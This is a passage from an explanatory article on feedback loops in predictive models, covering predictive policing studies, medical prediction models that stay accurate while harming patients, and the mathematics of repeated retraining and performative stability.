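| Weight on patrol discoveries (w) | Share of patrols sent to B |
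|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4% (the correct share) |
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 53.6% |
| 0.9 | 62.4% |
| 1 | 100% |

Ensign and colleagues stress that residents' reports reduce the distortion without removing it. The table shows that its size depends heavily on the type of crime. The loop should be weak for burglary, which victims usually report themselves. Drug possession seldom has a victim who calls the police, so w is close to 1.

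### Drug arrests in Oakland

In the best-known demonstration, *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared drug arrests by the Oakland police in 2010 with an estimate of where drug users lived. They made the estimate by applying national health survey responses to a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as other parts of the city.

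Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the drug crime records for each day of 2011. It would have directed patrols at Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar for both groups. Lum and Isaac wrote that such software "is predicting future policing, not future crime". This result involves no feedback loop, because the algorithm reproduced a pattern already in its data.

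To test for a loop, they ran the algorithm on the same year again, adding 20% to the recorded crimes wherever it sent a patrol. The predicted rate in targeted squares rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. This shows what the algorithm would do if patrols uncovered extra crime, but the researchers assumed the 20% increase rather than measuring it.

Critics questioned whether people's homes are a good guide to where drug crimes happen. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) replied in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the incidents involved possession, not dealing, and that the loop appears even if the map of drug use is wrong. PredPol raised the more damaging objection that its product used neither drug offenses nor arrests. The Oakland study is therefore good evidence about what would happen if a department fed drug records to such an algorithm,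 but weak evidence about PredPol's customers.

### Harcourt's ratchet

The same arithmetic applies when police profile people instead of places. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued in *Against Prediction* (2007) that profiling produces a "ratchet effect". He defined this as a "disproportionality that grows over time" (quoted in Diggit Magazine) between the people who offend and the people police catch.

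A hypothetical town has 2,000 people in group A, 10% of whom carry drugs, and 8,000 in group B, 5% of whom do. Group A accounts for 200 of the 600 offenders, or a third. Police search 1,000 people a year. They choose people at random in the first year, then divide each year's searches between the groups in proportion to the previous year's arrests.

| Year | Searches (A / B) | Offenders found (A / B) | A's share of offenders found |
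|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 / 800 | 20 / 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 333 / 667 | 33 / 33 | 50% |
| 3 | 500 / 500 | 50 / 25 | 67% |
| 4 | 667 / 333 | 67 / 17 | 80% |

Neither group's behavior has changed, yet by the fourth year 80% of the people arrested come from group A. Searches still lead to arrests 10% of the time for A and 5% for B, so a police chief who divided arrests by searches would not mistake the trend for a rise in crime. But a chief who wanted as many arrests as possible would still search A more, and group A's share of arrests would still grow.

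The example assumes that people offend at the same rate however closely police watch them. If members of group A stopped carrying drugs once searches increased, fewer searches would succeed and the ratchet would slow or stop. Harcourt argued separately that searching the minority more means searching the majority less, and that members of the majority may then offend more. In *Harcourt contra divinationem*, a review of the book, Shalizi considers this argument proved within its model. If the extra searches cut offending in A by one percentage point and the reduction in searches raised it in B by one point, the town would have 20 fewer offenders in A and 80 more in B.

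*Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2018), an economist's reply, objects that the ratchet argument depends on two questionable assumptions, one of which is that profiling is perfectly efficient. Harcourt acknowledged that the available data on highway searches could not show whether a ratchet occurs, because they don't measure how often each group offends or how it responds to policing. The ratchet follows logically from its assumptions, but how often it happens is still unknown.

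### The Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analyzed a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. On each day the trial was running in a division, officers there received a map with 20 target squares to patrol when they had time. PredPol's algorithm picked the squares on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst picked them on the others. The officers did not know who or what had picked them. The targeted crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and the algorithm used reported crimes, not arrests.

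The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across whole divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the target squares (p = 0.40). Arrests inside the squares roughly doubled on the algorithm's days. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm selecting squares with more crime, because arrests per recorded crime were similar on both kinds of day in two divisions and lower on the algorithm's days in the third (8.5% against 14.9%). But if patrols recorded offenses that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, recorded crimes would rise along with arrests, and dividing one by the other would hide some of the patrols' effect on arrests.

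The null result is useful evidence against one specific fear, that officers holding an algorithm's map will at once arrest a higher proportion of minority residents than officers holding an analyst's map. A small difference could still have escaped notice, since a nonsignificant result does not show that two rates are equal. And if the analysts' maps were biased, an equally biased algorithm would have passed the test. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether arrests were biased under both methods, and that they had no data on stops and searches that didn't lead to an arrest. (Brantingham and Mohler founded PredPol, as The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias* (2020) notes.)

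The trial could not detect a feedback loop. The method changed from day to day within the same division, so crimes recorded on analyst days and algorithm days entered the same database, and the next prediction drew on both. Any distortion that built up over the months would have affected both kinds of day. To detect it, a police department would have to assign each district to one method and keep it on that method for a long time.

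### When patrols prevent the crime they were sent to find

Patrols can also make a crime prediction wrong by deterring the crime. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, measured this effect in a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol to select map squares for patrol. In November 2019 the police added two types of burglary to the crimes used to select the squares. PredPol kept calculating squares from the original list of crimes but no longer sent them to officers. This let Jabri compare squares that officers received with squares that the same formula had chosen but nobody was told to patrol, after adjusting for each square's earlier crime.

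There were about 3 fewer serious property and violent crime incidents per 1,000 squares where officers had the map, a reduction of nearly 30%, and the crime did not seem to move to neighboring squares. Reports of gunfire rose by a little over 0.5 per 1,000 squares, perhaps because officers heard shots themselves or residents were more willing to call. Traffic incidents seemed to rise too, although that evidence is weaker.

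Gunfire reports were one of the inputs to PredPol's predictions, so the patrols increased some of the records that would send police back to the same places. But they reduced serious crime by several times as much, and most of those crimes were inputs as well. On balance, the patrols in this jurisdiction probably weakened the feedback loop. A department that used traffic stops to choose which squares to patrol might have had the opposite result. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes go into the prediction.

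As crime fell, arrests of white people for serious violent crime also fell in and around the target squares, but arrests of Black people did not. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.019). This is some evidence of the racial disparity that the Los Angeles trial did not find, but the two studies made different comparisons. Jabri compared squares on the officers' map with squares that were not on it, whereas the Los Angeles officers always had a map.

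Critics of an algorithm should also consider what it replaces. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's method with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to areas where crime has been high, over 300 simulated days in Baltimore. Both produced feedback loops. PredPol's method was fairer and more accurate over that period, but its bias grew faster, so it might have become the worse of the two later. In some simulations, the bias led to too many patrols in white neighborhoods, the reverse of the Oakland result.

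### Crimes that victims do not report

Developers responded to the Oakland study by pointing out that their systems rely on victims' reports. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested whether this avoids the problem. They used a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, in which the share of victims who had reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33% across 19 districts.

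In the district of Usaquén, 18% of people had been victims within half a year, the highest rate in the city, but only 13% of the victims told the police, or about 2.3 reports per 100 residents. In Kennedy, 13% had been victims and 28% of them reported it, or about 3.6 reports per 100 residents. Police records would therefore rank the two districts in the wrong order.

The researchers simulated six years of crime with these rates and trained a model like PredPol's on the reported crimes alone. Each day the model selected the 50 one-kilometer squares with the most predicted crime. It predicted only about a fifth as many hot spots in Usaquén as there really were, and about 26% too many in Kennedy. These errors arose without any feedback from patrols, and Ensign and colleagues' correction would not fix them because it relies on residents' reports being accurate.

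It is hard to guess which way uneven reporting will distort the records. Akpinar and colleagues cite an American study in which victims reported 44% of assaults where the victim and the offender were both Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial combinations, so the records do not necessarily understate crime in Black neighborhoods. Policing can also change how many people report crimes. Research reviewed in *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) found that residents who see the police as just and legitimate are more willing to report. Heavy-handed patrols could therefore reduce reports from the places they target, which would create another feedback loop.

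### Checking police records against other data

To measure how far police records differ from actual crime, researchers need a source that does not depend on the police. Victimization surveys ask a random sample of people what happened to them, whether or not they reported it. The US survey for 2018 found that victims had reported 63% of robberies to the police but only 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. Drug use has no victim to interview, but health surveys can ask people about their own use.

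These surveys measure crime well across a country but poorly on a particular street. The US government publishes its results for the nation and for urban, suburban and rural areas, which are much too broad to check a map of 500-foot squares. Bogotá's survey is unusually detailed, but its 10,000 people are spread over 19 districts, or about 530 in each, of whom perhaps 60 were victims. If 20% of those 60 reported the crime, the standard error of that rate is about 5 percentage points, enough to hide many of the differences between districts. Across the nearly 900 squares on the map, the same survey would average about 11 people and one or two victims per square.

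Akpinar and colleagues tried dividing each square's predicted crime by its district's reporting rate. This gave most districts roughly the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares, because every square in a district got the same correction. The survey also reaches people at home, which may be far from where the crime happened. Some people hide drug use even from a health survey, although Lum and Isaac reasonably argue that they have more reason to hide it from the police.

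A cheaper check is to compare areas with each other. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a method that groups areas with similar crime patterns and looks for those whose reporting differs from the rest of their group. These differences can show auditors where to look, but the paper warns that they don't estimate how much crime is missing from the records. If all the areas in a group underreport equally, none will stand out.

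### Where police use these systems now

American police still use software to predict where crime will happen. Baltimore's police began using such tools in about 2018, and Semsar and colleagues report that the department now relies on AI more than before. R Street Institute's July 2026 review, *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, describes the results of these predictions as mixed and the tools as promising only if police confirm that they work. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. Later that year, The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) described an analysis of 5.9 million of the company's predictions. The analysis found persistent differences in race and income between the neighborhoods the software targeted and those it did not.

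Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover forecasts of where crime will happen, which are the subject of most research on feedback loops.

In the United States, software now also selects vehicles for police to stop. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) summarizes 2025 Associated Press reporting on a US Border Patrol program that scans records from automated license plate readers and flags vehicles whose driving patterns look suspicious. The American Civil Liberties Union has listed such stops by Border Patrol and police in California, Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin. The news site 404 Media reported in September 2026 that teams at the Department of Homeland Security also flag people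 for stops and searches based on their financial activity.

Officers can find drugs or an immigration offense only in the cars they stop. If an agency counted those finds as successes and retrained its software on them, it would have the same problem as the officer with the urn. The agency could measure how much the software helps by stopping and searching some unflagged cars at random and comparing the results, but this would burden drivers nobody suspects and raise its own legal objections. To discount the finds instead, the agency would need records of which stops the software prompted. According to Laperruque, officers in the known cases gave another reason for the stop, and the software's role came out only through drivers' inquiries and court proceedings.

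## Can a harmful medical model look accurate after deployment?

A medical model can make patients worse off and still score as well after deployment as before, or even better, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025). Medical models seem easier to check than those used for bail or lending because hospitals usually learn what happened to their patients, including those a model rated as hopeless, but their records show only what happened under the treatment that the prediction led to.

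### A rule for withholding radiotherapy

In their main example, which is hypothetical, a medical center gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise giving it to fewer people. The center decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest, so researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumors tend to die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the center is now treating the wrong patients.

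Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumors and 100 have fast-growing tumors. With radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 45 of the second survive for six months. Without it, 60 of the first group would still survive, but only 25 of the second would.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | All survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 | 45 | 105 | 0.58 |
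| Only slow-growing (the model's rule) | 60 | 25 | 85 | 0.68 |
| Only fast-growing | 60 | 45 | 105 | 0.58 |

The AUC is calculated from pairs of one survivor and one patient who died. The model ranks a pair correctly if only the survivor had a slow-growing tumor, and a tie counts as half. When everyone gets treatment, 33% of pairs are correct and 49% are ties, so the AUC is 0.58. Under the model's rule, 46% are correct and 44% are ties, so the AUC is 0.68.

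Twenty patients die who would have lived, and the model's AUC rises by 0.10. The opposite rule, in the last row, would have spared 100 people the side effects without causing any deaths, but the AUC would have stayed the same. A center that compared the two rules by AUC would choose the one that leads to 20 more deaths.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *self-fulfilling* if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before, and *harmful* if some group of patients does worse than under the old treatment policy. They prove that some models are both, using a deliberately simple setting in which the model has a single yes-or-no feature and the mix of patients stays the same. Before deployment, doctors treated either everyone or no one. After deployment, they treat the patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold.

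In this setting, only one group's treatment changes, so only that group's outcomes can change. If that group was already expected to do worse and loses a treatment that was helping, the gap between the groups' outcomes widens and the model ranks patients more accurately. This happens whether the model ranked patients well or badly before, so a successful test on past records doesn't protect against it.

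The researchers also calculated results for many invented combinations of risks and treatment effects. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even without extreme effects, and some gained more than 0.1 in AUC, but these calculations can't show how many real models have the problem. Doctors do use some scores in the way the example describes. The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, for instance, is meant to help them avoid overtreating patients with poor prospects. Whether that helps or harms those patients depends on how much they would have gained from treatment, which the score does not measure.

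### When lower accuracy is good news

Under the same assumptions, anyone who knows the old policy and the new one can work out what a change in AUC means:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients expected to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients expected to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
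| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy center is in the first row. The last row describes a typical warning system, which prompts doctors to treat high-risk patients who would otherwise go untreated. Such a system loses accuracy if the treatment works, like the hospital model whose prevented readmissions counted as false alarms.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors respond to its warnings with fluids and a steroid. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would go into shock without treatment, and leaves another 100 unflagged, 10 of whom would. Its AUC is 0.70. If treatment cuts the 40 cases to 15, the AUC drops to 0.56, although 25 people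 have avoided shock. If treatment cuts the 40 cases to 5, the AUC drops to 0.41, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

In 2019, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned that prognostic models would become "victims of their own success", which became the usual name for this problem. A hospital that judged the sepsis model by its AUC might switch it off and lose the benefit.

A sepsis model from the software company Epic, in use at hundreds of US hospitals, had an AUC of only 0.63 when researchers tested it at a large academic center. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that a result like this could come from a model that helps patients as well as from one that predicts badly. Preventing sepsis can even raise the share of cases recorded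 as missed, because a flagged patient who never develops sepsis isn't counted as a case. But if the model had really caught two-thirds of cases, doctors would have had to prevent three-quarters of the cases it flagged for it to appear to miss two-thirds. That seems far too many, so most of the shortfall was probably due to poor prediction.

The table is limited because most hospitals already treat some patients and not others. Both groups' treatment may therefore change at once, and the AUC could move either way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend using the table only to work out afterwards whether a model did harm, when nobody tested it properly beforehand.

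### Why perfect calibration would mean nothing had changed

The radiotherapy model would have failed a calibration check. It predicted that 45% of patients with fast-growing tumors would survive, and after deployment only 25% did. Researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination, so the discrepancy could easily go unnoticed.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result about calibration. Suppose a model is well calibrated on past records and stays well calibrated after doctors start using it to choose treatments. Each group's survival rate then matches the same prediction before and after deployment, so it has not changed. This is possible only if the group's treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment made no difference to survival. In this setting, developers who promise that a decision model will stay perfectly calibrated are therefore promising that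 it will have no effect on survival.

The result concerns averages within the groups the model can distinguish. For example, survival among patients with fast-growing tumors could stay at 45% even if withholding treatment led to the deaths of ten younger patients and saved ten older ones whom the treatment would have killed.

Miscalibration after deployment is therefore a sign that something has changed. If fewer patients survive than predicted in the group that lost its treatment, that suggests harm. But the same gap would appear if the hospital had begun to admit sicker patients.

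### Refitting a model to its own effects

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) notes growing acceptance that medical models need regular updating because patients and treatments change over time. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when the model itself causes the change.

One of their examples is a drug that raises the risk of an emergency hospital admission. Suppose 30% of patients on the drug need one, compared with 10% of similar patients not taking it. A model detects this difference and flags patients on the drug, and doctors take 80% of them off it. The admission rate among the flagged patients falls to 14%. The data still list them all as taking the drug, because the model uses records from before the doctors acted. A new model fitted to these data will rate the drug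 as only slightly risky. If the hospital switches to the new model, doctors will stop intervening and the rate will return to 30%.

The new model is accurate for a hospital where doctors see the old model's warnings, but those warnings stop when the new model replaces the old one. Liley and colleagues call replacing a model this way "naive updating". They show that repeated updates can make a patient's predicted risk alternate between two values, and that a better fitting method can produce worse measured performance. Managers might then reject a real improvement.

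If a prediction led doctors to withhold treatment, refitting the model makes the error more extreme. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whose chance of survival is at least 10% according to a model. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After a few years of such deaths, the refitted model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients. ECMO may have improved greatly in the meantime, but no transplant patient has received it, so the records don't reflect the improvement. At the radiotherapy center, a refitted model would predict 25% survival for fast-growing tumors and pass every calibration check from then on.

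Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, estimated the damage by simulation, using records of 130,000 patients from hospitals in New York and Boston. In one test, they divided the Boston intensive care records into ten periods and fitted a model to the first period's records to predict death. To simulate doctors using the model in the next period, they changed the recorded outcome to survival in 5% of the cases where it correctly predicted death, then refitted it to the altered records. After one refit, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. With the cut-off set to catch 90% of deaths, the model's *specificity* (the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged) fell from 44% to 27%.

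That is a startling drop from so few rescues, but the rescues caused only part of it. The researchers also assumed that doctors would neglect some patients the model had rated safe, so they changed 1% of those patients' outcomes from survival to death. If 100 of 1,000 patients would have died, the rescues save four or five people and the neglect kills about four. The simulation is therefore better evidence that a few altered outcomes can spoil a refit than that successful treatment alone would do so much damage. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that in the published version of the study, the model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after one refit.

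One model can also spoil the data used to fit another. In a second simulation, doctors used a model to prevent kidney injuries, which also prevented some of the deaths that would have followed. A new model fitted to those records to predict death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity.

Vaid and colleagues tried two ways to recover the lost accuracy. One recorded in the data whether anyone had acted on a patient's prediction, and the other removed patients whose predictions had been acted on. Both helped, but neither fully restored accuracy, and both require information that hospitals may not have. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to start tracking which patients a model's predictions have affected.

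### When a poor prognosis ends life support

The ECMO story is invented, but doctors have long faced the same problem with their own predictions. Many people remain in a coma after doctors restart their hearts. If the chance of recovery looks very poor, doctors and family may decide to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens and colleagues describe Hans, a 62-year-old whose family and doctor make this decision, which the paper considers potentially highly reasonable. But because Hans dies after life support is withdrawn, nobody will find out if the prognosis was wrong.

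In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) examined 2,391 cardiac arrest patients treated at one US center between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left the hospital alive, and 340 were declared brain-dead or left the hospital still unresponsive. The other 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest when doctors may have limited their care. The share of all patients with the potential for a good outcome therefore lies between 26%, if none of the 1,431 could have recovered, and 86%, if all of them could have. These bounds are of the same kind as those for jailed defendants, and the researchers consider them too wide to be useful.

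To narrow them, the researchers asked 38 specialists to review the 1,431 cases, with three or four judging each one. The specialists estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving the hospital alive if life support had continued.

| Specialists' estimates of the chance of recovery | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All below 1% | 518 | 36% |
| Some below 1%, some at least 1% | 686 | 48% |
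| All at least 1% | 227 | 16% |

So in 913 cases, at least one specialist put the chance of recovery at 1% or higher. The typical estimate was below 1%, and at least one specialist put the chance at 10% or higher in only 203 cases, so 913 is not a count of people who would have recovered. Families can also reasonably choose to end treatment when recovery is possible but likely to be poor. The specialists often disagreed about the same patient, which is more worrying. No one could check who was right, because the specialists had trained in hospitals where patients with a poor prognosis usually die after treatment is withdrawn.

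Better evidence comes from patients whose doctors kept treating them. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 people in Germany who were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest and whose life support continued for at least four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome.

Single warning signs in the first week were unreliable. Among patients who went on to do well, 5 of the 29 tested had lost their pupil and corneal reflexes, and 2 of 19 had brain-wave patterns that doctors class as highly malignant. Combinations of signs were much more reliable. All 16 patients who had at least two unfavorable signs at the end of two weeks had a poor outcome. That sample is small. Even if 10% of such patients recovered, a group of 16 would include no recoveries almost one time in five.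 But pairs of recommended tests gave the same result in larger groups of patients in South Korea and Italy, where doctors did not withdraw life support.

So a very poor prognosis after cardiac arrest can be right for reasons unrelated to withdrawing life support. But at Elmer's center, half of the withdrawals for a poor neurological prognosis came within 76 hours of the arrest, too early to see whether a bad sign would persist into the second week. That timing matters because four of the five German patients who did well despite a single bad sign in the first week no longer had any bad signs by the end of the second.

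A model trained on ordinary hospital records would learn from deaths after early withdrawal of treatment as if they were natural deaths. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This would weaken the loop, but the patients given the most weight would mostly be those whose doctors saw some hope, which is the selective labels problem again. The paper also suggests looking for patients who received treatment despite a poor prediction, though there may be few of them.

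### Measuring what the model does for patients

To find out whether a model helps, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomized trial. Some doctors or wards, chosen at random, get the model and the others don't, and researchers compare the two groups' patient outcomes rather than measuring the model's AUC. In the radiotherapy example, survival would be 52.5% without the model and 42.5% with it. A trial with about 400 patients on each side would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting that difference, but it would need more patients if whole wards were randomized, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes.

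Developers can also build a model that predicts a patient's outcome *under a stated treatment*. For a fast-growing tumor, such a model would give a 45% chance of survival with radiotherapy and 25% without. For a slow-growing tumor, it would give 60% either way. Doctors could then see which patients stand to benefit from radiotherapy. These predictions are also more likely to stay accurate when treatment policy changes, because withholding radiotherapy from more people does not make the 25% figure wrong.

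The second number is hard to get. The center had treated everyone, so its own records could not show how patients fared without radiotherapy, just as a lender with a strict cut-off has no repayment records for people below it. The data would have to come from a randomized trial of the treatment, or from hospitals that treated some patients and not others. With the hospital data, researchers must assume that they know every important reason why some patients got the treatment.

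Van Amsterdam and colleagues find that guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance. *Validation is not enough* (2026) reports that developers still usually justify clinical AI by reporting its discrimination and calibration on past data.

The main objection to trials is practical. Balcarcel and colleagues write that trials are often expensive, hard to organize or unethical, and can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date. They conclude that trials can't keep up with models that change continuously. *Prioritising deteriorating patients using time-to-event analysis* (2024) proposes running a smaller study first to identify likely benefits and obstacles and decide whether a full trial is worthwhile.

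But a hospital that skips the trial still changes how it treats people. Without a comparison group, it can't tell whether a fall in survival the next year was due to the model, a new drug or a bad flu season. Randomization can also be simple. A hospital that plans to introduce a model ward by ward can draw lots for the order, then compare wards that have the model with wards still waiting for it. The objection is strongest for a model that developers revise every few months, since each revision may change who gets treatment. It is much weaker for a model that doctors use to withhold a treatment known to work, because an error then harms patients and may improve the usual accuracy figures.

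## Where does repeated retraining lead?

Retraining has led to different results in the examples so far. In a simulation of Oakland, all the patrols ended up in one district. In Liley and colleagues' hospital example, the predicted risk could alternate between two values forever, while the radiotherapy center's model would settle on a survival rate of 25%. A single mathematical framework explains when retraining settles and shows that settling proves little.

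### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues describe a model by its parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. They write D(θ) for the distribution of features and outcomes that results once people act on model θ. For a lender, D(θ) would reflect both borrowers who default because the model raised their interest rate and applicants who close credit lines to get a better score.

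*Repeated risk minimization* is the formal name for always retraining on the latest data:

1. Put model θ₀ into use and collect data from D(θ₀).
2. Find the model with the lowest average loss on those data, where loss is a measure of error such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Call this model θ₁.
3. Put θ₁ into use, collect data from D(θ₁), and continue in the same way.

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on the data that this model induces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data that it would itself induce. A developer can check whether a model is stable by comparing it with other models on a single dataset, the one it induces. Checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how the world would respond to models that nobody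 has used. Repeated retraining is a search for a stable model only, and that model may not be optimal.

The framework assumes that the same model always leads to the same data. It therefore leaves out any lasting effects of earlier models and changes unrelated to the model, such as a recession.

### A forecast that settles at 20

Suppose a video platform forecasts how many hours a day people will spend watching each clip, and displays clips with high forecasts more prominently. People would watch one particular clip for 10 hours a day if its forecast were 0, and each hour in the forecast adds half an hour of viewing. If the forecast is p, average viewing is therefore 10 + p/2 hours a day.

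The platform starts with a forecast of 0 and records 10 hours of viewing, so the retrained forecast is 10. That forecast leads to 15 hours of viewing, the next to 17.5, and the next to 18.75. When the forecast is 20, people watch for 10 + 20/2 = 20 hours, so retraining changes nothing. Each round of retraining halves the gap between the forecast and 20, so a platform that started at 40 would also approach 20, with forecasts of 30, 25 and 22.5.

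Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyzes the general form of this example, in which the average outcome is s + bp. Here s is the *stable signal*, the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, and b is the strength of the feedback. Unless b is exactly 1, there is one stable forecast, s / (1 − b), and each round of retraining multiplies the distance from it by b. With s = 10 and a first forecast of 0, the results are as follows:

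| Feedback (b) | Next four forecasts | Where retraining leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Settles at 20 |
| 0.9 | 10, 19, 27.1, 34.4 | Settles at 100, slowly |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | Settles at 6.67 |
| −1 | 10, 0, 10, 0 | Alternates forever |
| 1 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | Grows without limit |
| 1.5 | 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25 | Grows ever faster |

Under negative feedback, a higher forecast lowers the outcome, as with traffic. Positive feedback makes a forecast partly self-fulfilling. Retraining can settle under either kind if the feedback is weak enough.

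### When retraining settles

Most models have many parameters, and their developers may use other measures of loss. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining still converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

εβ/γ < 1.

- ε is the *sensitivity* of the data to the model. If two models differ by one unit, the data they induce differ by at most ε. The difference between datasets is the "earth mover's distance", the smallest average distance by which cases would have to move to turn one dataset into the other.
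- β is the *smoothness* of the loss. It limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a case or the model changes slightly. A large β means that a small shift in the data may greatly change the direction in which training pushes the model.
- γ is the *strong convexity* of the loss, or how sharply it curves upward on either side of its lowest point. If the loss is almost flat near the bottom, a small shift in the data can move the lowest point a long way.

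Retraining two different models multiplies the distance between them by at most εβ/γ. In the video example, raising the forecast by one hour raises viewing by half an hour, so ε is 0.5. For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the ratio is 0.5, which is why the distance from 20 halved each time. Ten rounds at this ratio cut the distance by a factor of about 1,000, which would take 66 rounds at a ratio of 0.9.

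*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, points out that the theorem gives no guarantee if any of its assumptions fails. Retraining may still settle, but Perdomo and colleagues found examples in which it does not. In one, the model has a single parameter between −1 and 1, and the loss is a straight line instead of a curve. The lowest point of a straight line is always at one end, so retraining jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly the model affects the data.

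Retraining can also fail to settle when people's behavior changes abruptly at a threshold. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever a navigation service forecasts at least a 50% chance of a traffic jam, and fill the road whenever the forecast is lower. A forecast of 0% causes a jam, so the retrained forecast is 100%. That forecast keeps the road clear, so the next one is 0% again. No stable forecast exists. The forecast with the lowest squared error is 50%, although it is off by 50 percentage points every day because the road stays clear.

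If people react in the opposite way, there can be more than one stable forecast. Suppose the depositors of Merton's imaginary bank withdraw their money whenever the forecast chance of failure is at least 50%. If the first forecast is 40%, the bank survives and retraining settles at 0%. If it is 60%, the bank fails, and a model retrained on the failures of similar banks settles at 100%. In both cases, the later records match the retrained model's forecast.

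Hardt shows that retraining can settle even under strong feedback if developers add a penalty for large predictions. Developers normally use such penalties, called *regularization*, to keep a model from fitting noise. With a penalty of size δ, each new forecast is (s + bp) / (1 + δ). In the last row of the table, where b is 1.5, a penalty of 1 makes the forecasts settle at 20 instead of growing without limit. But at a forecast of 20, people watch for 10 + 1.5 × 20 = 40 hours, so the forecast stays at half the true figure however often the platform retrains. The forecasts can still be useful for ranking clips, because a clip with a stable signal of 5 would settle at a forecast of 10, half that of the first clip.

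### What a settled forecast can hide

At a forecast of 20 hours, the platform's model is perfectly calibrated and retraining never changes it. Without a positive forecast, people would have watched the clip for only 10 hours, so the forecast causes half the viewing. An analyst who used the 20 hours to measure how much people like the clip would overstate its appeal by a factor of two.

Retraining can also produce the wrong ranking, because feedback may be stronger for some clips than others, so that clips are not all overstated by the same factor. Suppose clip A has a stable signal of 10 and feedback of 0.5, while clip B has a stable signal of 12 and feedback of 0.2. Retraining settles at predictions of 20 hours for A and 15 for B. Without the promotion, people would prefer B, but the stable model ranks A higher, and every new batch of data matches that ranking.

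Stability does not show that a model does any good, either. The radiotherapy center's refitted model is stable, even though 20 of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumors die because the center follows it. The loss does not penalize those deaths, because it measures only the difference between predictions and outcomes.

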